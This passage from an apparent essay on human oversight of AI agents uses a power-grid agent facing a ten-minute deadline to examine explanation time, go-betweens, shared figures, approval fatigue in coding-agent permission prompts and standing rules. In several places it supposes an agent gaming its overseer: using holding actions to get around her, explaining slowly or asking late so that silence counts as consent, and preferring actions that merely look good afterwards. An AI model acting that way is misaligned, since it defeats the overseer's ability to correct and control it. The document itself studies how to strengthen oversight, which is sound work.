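| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well ahead of physicists who worked nearby but outside the specialty. Only three specialists answered and four marked, so a gap of two points means little, but a gap of six or eight is harder to dismiss.

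The last column matters more for oversight. Social scientists with no background gave all four groups nearly the same marks, and put Collins first. The duty manager would be in the same position if she had to decide which of two fluent advisers understood the grid. The utility therefore has to choose its go-between in advance, using a test that engineers mark.

### Judgement, and the years it takes

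Fluency in a field's language may not bring judgement. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed to detect gravitational waves decades earlier, published a paper linking those signals to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists in the field and found that only he had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that the others ignored the paper, although to an outsider it looked like a potential Nobel Prize. In 2015 the paper still passed the software that screened submissions to the main online archive of physics papers.

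Collins replies that this judgement is also part of expertise, and that immersion teaches it. He calls the ability to judge one's fellow experts domain-specific discrimination, and he found it the hardest part of his expertise to keep. When LIGO detected its first signal in 2015, he sorted through two days of the project's emails and roughly knew only 20 of the 45 people who had written them. He could not tell how seriously to take the others' arguments.

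His technical knowledge was also out of date. One question in the second test was about which noise is avoided by putting a detector underground. Collins thought the physicists were wrong because he remembered the effect of changing air density. But during the previous decade, researchers had found that effect to be small and had started worrying about ripples in the ground instead. A go-between whose knowledge is out of date can therefore be confidently wrong, and the overseer has no way to notice.

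The other objection is that interactional expertise takes too long to acquire. Collins passed the first test after nearly a decade of deep immersion, and he and Evans admit that few researchers can match that. They reply that interactional expertise can be useful even if it isn't enough to pass an imitation game, and that people should instead ask which questions they would fail and whether those failures matter for their claims.

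*Integrating ethicists and social scientists into cutting edge research and technological development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) gives examples of partial expertise. Michael Gorman, a psychologist, spent parts of two years with a materials scientist and a student. He learned enough to discuss which experiments to run, though almost certainly far less than Collins knew. Shannon Conley, a political scientist with no background in genetics, joined a genetics laboratory for three months and learned to copy DNA by a standard method. She became good enough to teach it to a doctoral student elsewhere. The laboratory staff distrusted her at first but began to treat her more as a member.

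Conley's case suggests that a little practice can speed up learning the language, even if it isn't strictly necessary. A go-between for the grid agent might learn faster by running a few simulations than by reading its reports. *On interactional expertise* warns that stretching the term to cover activists, critics and journalists alike could make it worthless as a qualification. A utility would have to specify what its go-between can judge.

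### How physicists and engineers built radar

In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison describes how people can cooperate with limited shared understanding. Two peoples can agree on the terms of a trade even if they disagree about what the goods mean. If they keep trading, they may develop a pidgin, a simplified language for trading, which can grow into a creole, a full language that children learn as their own. Galison argues that groups of scientists do the same, and he calls the setting where they coordinate a trading zone.

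His main case is the Radiation Laboratory, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 1940 to develop radar that used microwaves.

1. The engineers knew how to design radio circuits, but their rules failed for microwaves. The waves are about as long as ordinary components, so the energy would radiate away.
2. The physicists could describe microwaves inside hollow metal pipes with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. Solving the equations afresh for every junction was too cumbersome for practical design.
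3. Engineers already had a way to simplify a complicated device such as a loudspeaker. They replaced it in their calculations with an imaginary circuit of simple parts that gave the same output for the same input.
4. The physicist Julian Schwinger and his group worked out equivalent circuits of this kind for microwave equipment. Engineers could then use ordinary circuit algebra without solving Maxwell's equations each time.

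Galison argues that this was not translation, because the terms were new to both sides. Microwaves have no simple counterpart to the voltages and currents of ordinary circuits, so the engineers could not keep their old meanings unchanged. The physicists left out details of the fields that did not affect the result.

In Galison's *Trading with the Enemy*, trade does not require equals. Physicists had more prestige than radio engineers, but influence ran both ways. The engineers' habit of ignoring whatever does not affect the output later shaped Schwinger's work on the quantum theory of light and electrons. The overseer may likewise have something to teach the agent, such as which outcomes she needs to know about.

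The radar groups had other advantages over an agent and its overseer. Both groups knew algebra, wanted to win the same war and worked in the same rooms for years. Even so, one physicist at the laboratory complained that seminars lacked detail and that people did not read the written reports, and recommended putting people in the same group. An agent cannot expect to introduce a shared language during an emergency.

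### Four kinds of trading zone

In 2007 Collins, Evans and Gorman sorted trading zones by whether the groups cooperate willingly and whether they end up with one culture or remain distinct.

| Type | How it works | What it might look like in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-language | Willing groups build a new common language | Managers and engineers develop a new specialism around the agent |
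| Fractionated | Willing groups stay distinct and share an object or a go-between | The manager uses an agreed figure, or relies on a fluent engineer |
| Subversive | One group's language displaces the other's | Nobody can discuss the grid except in the agent's terms |
| Enforced | One group makes the other comply, with little shared understanding | The manager must cut power whenever a light turns red |

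The fractionated kind is the quickest to set up for an overseer. It can turn into an enforced one, with no change to the display, if the utility starts to punish managers who question the agent's figure. The manager would still press the button, but she would no longer be overseeing the agent.

### One agreed number

Suppose that on a quiet day the utility's engineers and managers agree on a figure called the margin to collapse. It is how many more megawatts customers could draw before the region goes dark, assuming no help from the neighbouring utility. The duty manager already understands load, so she can use the figure without knowing about reactive power. She also learns that the margin can be small even when every line is within its limit. They agree that below 50 megawatts she should phone the neighbour, and cut power to a district if no help is available.

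Tonight the load is 915 megawatts and the agent puts the point of collapse at 945. The load is rising by 3 megawatts a minute, so the 30-megawatt margin will be gone in ten minutes. Cutting a district that draws 60 megawatts would raise the margin to 90. If the neighbour can help, the point of collapse rises to 1,025 and the margin to 110, with no cut. Reading the figure takes her 20 seconds and the phone call perhaps two minutes, which leaves more than seven minutes to decide.

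The manager cannot tell whether the agent has calculated 945 correctly, but a shared number makes outside checks possible. Galison describes mathematicians and string theorists who counted the same family of curves, each using methods the other could not follow. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists 317,206,375. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected count matched the physicists'. A utility could do something similar by running a second program that estimates the point of collapse in a different way, and warning the manager whenever the two estimates disagree. This would not catch an error in readings that both programs use.

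An agreed figure works only for the danger it measures. Suppose the agent suspects that cutting this district would set off a failure nobody has seen before. The margin would still rise to 90, and the shared vocabulary has no term for the agent's worry. The same is true of a danger that calls for a framework change, so the agent needs a way to tell the manager when the figure is not enough.

### An engineer between the agent and the manager

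A go-between can handle cases that nobody planned for. Suppose a shift engineer already has items 1 to 7. He spends 100 seconds checking tonight's readings while the manager phones the neighbour about item 9. He then spends 100 seconds telling her that the region is close to a failure her display can't show, and another 100 going through the case for the cut. This takes five minutes instead of ten.

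The manager is as far from the conclusion as before, because she still lacks items 5 to 7. The gap between the agent and the engineer is short, but the gap between the engineer and the manager is short only because she accepts his word on the physics. Trusting him is reasonable if the utility has tested him and he has nothing to gain from the cut. If she had to follow every step herself, he would save time only if he explained the steps better than the agent.

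Each handover can also go wrong. If the agent's message reaches the engineer intact 90% of the time, his reaches the manager intact 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, both handovers succeed only 81% of the time. If there was time for the agent to explain directly to the manager, and she understood 85% of the time, that would be better. The manager and the agent can reduce the risk if she repeats the engineer's message in her own words and the agent checks it.

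### Whether a language model can be the go-between

An AI system that explains other AI systems would cost less than having an engineer on every shift. Language models look like the extreme case of interactional expertise, since a model trained only on text has learned the language of physics without ever building a detector.

Collins does not accept this. In the 1990s he agreed with Lenat that an individual can learn a language without an ordinary body, but held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) points out that ChatGPT gives fabrications as fluently as facts. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) revisits how gravitational-wave physicists chose to ignore a fringe paper, and compares how scientists build knowledge with how language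 models gather data.

Collins's two lapses show what this objection covers. Published reviews from 2000 and 2011 record the change in thinking about underground detectors, so a model that had read both could have avoided his mistake. Physicists knew from one another about Weber's loss of credibility in 1996, but nothing in the paper showed it. Later histories, including Collins's, have put that judgement in writing, so a current model may well reproduce it. The model would have more trouble judging a dispute that began last month. In a control room, the equivalent might be a sensor that everyone on the night shift knows to distrust but nobody has reported.

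For oversight, whether people make better decisions with the model's help matters much more than whether we call its fluency expertise. The imitation game measures answers, and Collins and Evans themselves deny that passing it defines interactional expertise.

### Assistants that prepare material for people

Some developers are building AI assistants for this purpose. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes the work of Transluce, which develops tools for overseeing AI systems. One tool, Docent, takes a large collection of an agent's transcripts and a rough description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It produces a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour, and human experts can then criticise the rubric.

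A rubric is a small shared language. People often disagree about what counts as sycophancy, and writing the rule down exposes the disagreement before anyone counts cases. Transluce also trains investigator agents to search for situations that trigger a behaviour described in a rubric. In one case they found a conversation in which a model encouraged a simulated, distressed user to self-harm. Such behaviour is rare and therefore hard to find, but a person can judge the result almost immediately, so an assistant can close this evidential gap well.

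Schwettmann's talk does not report whether people who use these tools make fewer mistakes, and evidence on that is limited. The spreadsheet agent PISTA helped people explain its work but did not clearly help them find more problems in it. The jury of models missed most of the faulty code analyses. AI interpreters may therefore be better at making material readable than at noticing when it is wrong.

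An overseer can test an assistant on cases whose answers engineers already know, including some in which the agent is wrong. She would judge some cases with the assistant's help and others without it. If the help lets her understand more but she approves just as many bad proposals, the assistant has not improved her oversight.

### Premises that disappear in the retelling

Interpreters and shared figures mainly help with missing concepts and observations. An engineer can supply a concept or vouch for it, and an assistant can pick the few readings that matter out of thousands. Interpreters and figures help less with unstated premises, because people who work the same way tend to share the same assumptions. An engineer who has never seen the neighbour send power in winter may not think to mention item 9. An AI interpreter that learned from the same records as the agent may leave it out for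 the same reason.

A shared figure can make an assumption even harder to notice. If the screen shows only "margin: 30 megawatts", the manager may have forgotten that this figure assumes no help from the neighbour. Showing both figures, 30 without help and 110 with it, would prompt her to make the call. Designers can do this only for assumptions they have thought of. They may not have anticipated, for example, that the agent assumes the steelworks will run all night when the manager knows it closes at ten.

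Collins found Barish's premise by asking what was different about the new machine. Before she approves the cut, the manager could similarly ask the engineer or the assistant what would have to be different tonight for the agent to advise waiting. The answer should include the neighbour, and the manager may be able to add the steelworks.

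## Explaining when the overseer must answer quickly

The duty manager may not have the minute or two it takes to ask an engineer what would have to be different tonight. The earlier figure of 100 seconds an item came from dividing her ten minutes by six items, but a close deadline doesn't help her learn about reactive power any faster. If each item takes her two minutes instead, the explanation will take 12 minutes, two more than she has.

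Explanation time, the minutes of the overseer's attention that one query takes, depends on what she learned before the alarm. If someone taught her items 5 to 7 last month and she remembers them, she lacks only tonight's readings, the assumption about the neighbour and the conclusion. Explaining these takes six minutes, which leaves her four to decide.

### Fewer questions can mean more work

Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent asks its mentor less often as it learns, but the mentor's total work can still grow if each query takes longer to explain. Suppose an early agent asks 1,000 questions a year and each takes two minutes to answer. Its overseer spends about 33 hours a year answering them. If a more capable successor asks only 100 questions but each takes 30 minutes, she spends 50 hours. At 100 questions, her total falls only if they average less than 20 minutes each.

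These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. An agent that has learned the routine cases asks only about cases its experience doesn't cover, which probably take the longest to explain.

Most utilities could spare fifty hours a year, or about an hour a week. But queries may arrive together. If six come in during one hour of a storm and each takes 12 minutes to explain, the manager needs 72 minutes. A second manager would solve that problem, but would help little with a single 12-minute query due in ten minutes.

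### How fast people take things in

Reading speed explains little of the 12 minutes. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* found that the same adults averaged 252 words a minute reading silently, 160 reading aloud and 175 talking about familiar topics. The grid agent's explanation was about 350 words long, so the manager could read it in under a minute and a half or hear it in about two minutes. She would spend the rest of the time working out what it means.

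Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, the 10-bit figure averages activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much a person reduces uncertainty about a task's outcome each second, so choosing a different key while typing counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't.

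Other methods give different rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word of English conversation is in context, and got 13 bits a second. This rate is lower because context makes each word less surprising to the listener. At these rates, the 2,100 bits of the grid explanation would take between one and three and a half minutes, again far less than 12.

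The figure of 10 bits is also contested. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that it seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information people process. Judging a proposal is deliberate, so their objection doesn't suggest that the manager can do it faster. A bigger problem with applying the figure to her is that people typing or reading already know the letters and words they are choosing between, whereas she has to learn what her choices mean. Pressing "approve" or "reject" conveys at most one bit by the same measure, and she can do that in a moment without understanding the proposal.

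The overseer also needs time to turn her attention to the problem. Researchers have studied this in self-driving cars that hand control back to the driver. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and had the car ask them to take over when there was no emergency. Drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to do so, and usually longer if they had been reading. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, also used a simulator and found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after the handover to hold their lane steadily.

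Those drivers already knew how to drive, so the delay reflects only the time they needed to regain attention and a sense of the situation. A manager who was doing paperwork when the alarm sounded would need similar time before starting on item 5. The fact that she has started to respond is also poor evidence that she is ready, since the drivers took the wheel well before they could steer steadily.

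### What people do when an agent keeps asking

Coding agents provide the best data on frequent queries, because many ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people approve without looking.

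In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automatic check, in which a separate model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding human review after the check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

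Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default in its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constantly confirming commands wears people out, but points out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the commands.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. A plan describes aims and methods, which the user may know more about than the agent, while judging a command requires knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that permission prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The agent could narrow this evidential gap by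 listing the files that will change.

Experience changes how people supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. The usage data can't separate these explanations, and both may be true of the same person.

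Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after controlling for how much and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved without close review more often than others did. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

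Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to passwords and other secrets. An agent may get a more careful answer by giving the overseer something concrete to inspect than by reminding her of the danger.

### What questions buy in half an hour

A manager who asks the agent questions will understand more than one who clicks through prompts, but asking takes time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes and a coding agent to predict which employees would leave a firm. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used for prediction, so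 its very high accuracy was meaningless.

Fifteen people submitted a working model. Eleven of the models contained this error, and none of the eleven people noticed, including four experts in data science.

In all seven sessions that ended with the participant understanding the work, the participant had asked questions or steered the agent critically. Their notebooks were 23% complete on average, compared with 74% in sessions where the participant aimed to finish. One designer spent the half hour asking good conceptual questions, built almost nothing, and could not recall the specifics afterwards. Ma and colleagues conclude that asking questions may help someone understand the work in front of them, but does not teach them the field well enough in one session to do the next piece. They describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, since the group was small and all from one company.

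If the same holds in a control room, the manager's questions during an alarm may help her judge tonight's cut but not shorten next month's alarm, because she would have to learn items 5 to 7 again.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the problem gets worse with time, because supervising an agent erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires. The overseer does less of the work herself and approves more of it. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system handles on its own, the less practice its operators get for the rare moments when they must intervene.

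Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train the agent on approvals as a sign of good work, a tired overseer who approves anything fluent will teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Her next decision will feel easier, but she will be more likely to get it wrong.

The position paper draws on earlier research, so it doesn't measure how fast skills fade. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, so it fits the argument about attention but provides no evidence about skill, which would take months to lose. The rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that at least some people stay alert.

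### Is the problem only the price of human time?

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that the more central problem is an AI that takes too many actions for people to judge them all, even though a person could eventually judge any one of them. He says people often imagine instead an AI whose actions no human could ever understand. The overseer needs to know how good an action is, but not what the best action would be. Developers therefore have to choose how much human time to allot to each action, and better oversight methods let them judge more accurately with the same budget.

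Suppose a utility's engineers can spend 2,000 hours a year checking 10,000 actions, or 12 minutes per action. If they spend one minute on each of 9,000 routine actions, they have almost two hours for each of the other 1,000. This works only if someone can tell which actions are routine.

Shlegeris expects that the first AI systems with transformative power won't be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would pass a review that used the project's whole budget, but very plausible that it would pass the few minutes of review an ordinary action gets. He also suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers may do better with a few expensive human judgements than with many cheap ones.

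Much of the evidence fits his view. Specialists followed the AI-written Navier–Stokes proof after spending weeks on it, and a duty manager could surely learn about voltage collapse with a few hours of teaching. The prompts that Claude Code users click through are mostly short commands that a developer could check one at a time.

Shlegeris concedes that some actions could be so subtle that no budget would be enough to explain them, which makes them in effect impossible to explain. But the argument already has problems with much less subtle actions.

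If oversight is budgeted in hours, ten hours from one person count the same as one hour from each of ten people. The two are equivalent for checking separate meter readings but not for learning a new concept, because hiring more overseers doesn't make any one of them learn ten times faster. If Anthropic's testers are typical, overseers also use their time less effectively late in a session.

More time may not help with obfuscated arguments either. In the prime-number example, neither debater could find the false half of the claim by examining the pieces more closely, and a human reviewer with more time would be in the same position. A comment on Shlegeris's post suggests that this makes the problem more than one of quantity.

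For the duty manager, the answer would come too late. Shlegeris distinguishes this kind of problem, high latency, from low throughput, which means too few judgements for the money. Even a utility with unlimited funds would have only ten minutes tonight, so it has to spend the money beforehand.

### Seven ways to spend ten minutes

The choices differ mainly in when the overseer does her thinking. The table assumes two minutes an item and the grid example's numbers.

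| Response | Explanation during the alarm | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain everything now | 12 minutes | Nothing in advance | The deadline passes first |
| Teach items 5 to 7 in advance | 6 minutes | Training time for every manager | She forgets, or tonight's danger needs another concept |
| Ask earlier | None, if she hears the case before the alarm | More false alarms | She stops taking warnings seriously |
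| Take a safe holding action | 12 minutes, with a later deadline | Whatever the holding action disrupts | The action does harm, or the agent uses it to get around her |
| Follow a standing rule | 2 to 3 minutes | Planning by engineers and managers | The situation is one the rule's authors didn't foresee |
| Refuse whatever she doesn't understand | None | Every good proposal she can't follow | Refusing is itself the disaster |
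| Let the agent act and explain later | None | Her chance to say no | The damage is permanent |

Teaching managers in advance only works if they remember what they learned. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that people need about seven practice opportunities to master one piece of knowledge. At two minutes per practice, three concepts take 42 minutes per manager, or a little over eight hours for a staff of twelve. The agent can then explain every later alarm of this kind in six fewer minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular exercises in which people do the task without AI, which would also slow the loss of skill. The utility still has to guess which concepts its managers will need, and nobody can teach them in advance about a danger that the agent alone noticed an hour ago.

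An agent that asks earlier is less certain that the emergency is real. In the grid example, load is rising by 3 megawatts a minute, and the grid would collapse at 945 megawatts. Thirty minutes before that point, load is 855 megawatts, and the agent can't yet be sure it will keep rising. If the agent asked then, the manager would have 18 minutes left after a full 12-minute explanation. But if only one early warning in five turns out to be real, she listens to five explanations, an hour in total, for each real emergency. If she remembered the concepts from the first one, the total would fall to 36 minutes.

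Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, also favour explaining before the agent acts, particularly when a mistake would be serious, so that the user can correct wrong assumptions. They warn that too much explanation can overwhelm people and weaken their oversight. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people object when an agent consults them at this stage, though some of those users may have changed their minds.

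A holding action gives the overseer more time without settling the question. Suppose the steelworks has agreed in advance to cut its demand by 15 megawatts on request. The cut would delay the collapse by five minutes, so the manager could hear all 12 minutes of explanation and have three left. She can approve the request immediately because she already knows what load is and that reducing it reduces strain.

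The agent should be limited in how often it can repeat the request. Four such cuts in one night would remove 60 megawatts, as much as the district the overseer has not yet agreed to disconnect. A holding action also has to be safe in both the likely and unlikely scenarios the agent is considering. If disconnecting a whole district might set off an unknown failure, disconnecting a steelworks might too. Stopping is an easy holding action for many tasks, such as editing a document, but not for flying an aircraft.

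### Rules agreed beforehand

By agreeing on the 50-megawatt rule on a quiet day, the engineers and managers did nearly all the thinking before anyone had to hurry. In some emergencies, utilities already go further and let automatic relays disconnect lines or customers within seconds, without anyone's approval.

Software users write standing rules too. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because they let the agent run any program in a general-purpose language. People probably wrote these rules to stop a repeated prompt, and ended up giving permission for everything.

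Narrower rules can still save a good deal of effort. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, reduced permission prompts by 84%. That is safe only if someone has set the boundaries correctly. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), the ConLeash system remembered the limits of each user's earlier approvals and let through 41.9% of requests because they fell within those limits. Only three of the 16 people in its user study said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Participants chose a limited permission in 46.3% of cases with ConLeash and 13.3% without it.

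A good rule for the duty manager would also have an expiration date. If the utility adds a power line, the 50-megawatt threshold may no longer be right, and a manager who has followed the rule for three years may not think to question it.

### Refusing, or finding out afterwards

An overseer who refuses everything she doesn't understand will never be persuaded by a confusing explanation to approve a harmful plan. She also limits the agent to plans she would have recognised as good. It may still be faster and more attentive than she is, but it can't use knowledge she lacks, such as its understanding of voltage collapse.

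The toy model of the cautious agent gives a rough estimate of the loss from always refusing. Under the agent's probabilities, cutting the district has an average value of 0.54 and waiting has 0.315. If those probabilities are right, an overseer who always refuses loses 0.225 on average each time. She can't tell whether they are right, but she also can't judge the consequences of waiting any better than those of cutting, so refusing still means approving something she doesn't understand.

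Refusing makes more sense if the situation won't get worse while the overseer waits. If an agent wants to delete ten years of records to free up storage, she can refuse tonight and hear its reasons next week.

Letting the agent act first suits actions that people can reverse. Anthropic had Claude assess almost a million actions that other companies' agents took through its service, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where changes are easy to undo. A power cut is harder to classify because engineers can reconnect a district within minutes once the grid is stable, but they can't undo any harm to patients in its hospital.

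Explaining later also gives only limited evidence that the action was needed. If the agent cuts power to the district and the region stays lit, the manager sees the same thing whether the cut prevented a blackout or was unnecessary. By then she has time to learn items 5 to 7, and engineers can rerun the evening in a simulation without the cut. But if the agent learns from her approval, it also has a reason to prefer actions that look good afterwards, including needless cuts.

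### When waiting is the dangerous choice

More explanation is worth having if it is likely enough to improve the decision and the situation is unlikely to get much worse in the meantime. Let $p$ be the chance that a few more minutes would stop a mistaken cut, $M$ the loss from that mistake, $h$ the chance that the delay lets the region go dark, and $B$ the loss from a regional blackout. The manager should take the extra minutes if

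$$p\,M > h\,B.$$

Suppose a needless cut does 1 unit of harm, a blackout does 50, and a two-minute call to the neighbour has a 30% chance of showing that the cut is unnecessary. The call would prevent 0.3 units of harm on average, so she should make it only if the delay adds less than a 0.6% chance of a blackout. The delay adds almost no risk with seven minutes left, but with one minute left, even a 10% added chance would mean 5 units of expected harm, so she should cut the district first and phone afterwards. If the neighbour can help, she can reconnect the district.

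Delay is the dangerous choice when the harm from waiting is large and will arrive before the overseer can learn anything that would change her mind. This is clearer when the proposed action is easier to undo than the harm it prevents. Her need to understand more isn't enough reason to wait, because she could always understand the grid a little better.

This reasoning depends on the deadline, which she has taken on trust. The less time an agent says she has, the more easily it can get her approval, even if it is wrong about the deadline or is proposing the cut for some other reason. She should therefore check the deadline first. If the screen shows a margin of 30 megawatts and a load rising by 3 megawatts a minute, she can calculate for herself that she has ten minutes, and check the margin against the second program's estimate.

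The utility also has to decide in advance what the agent should do if she hasn't answered by the deadline. At two minutes an item, she will have heard everything except the recommendation by then. If silence counts as refusal, the region loses power at that moment. If silence counts as consent, an agent can get its way by explaining slowly or asking late. As a compromise, the utility could let the agent cut power to the district without an answer only if both programs show a margin close to zero and the agent raised the alarm as soon as the margin fell below 50.
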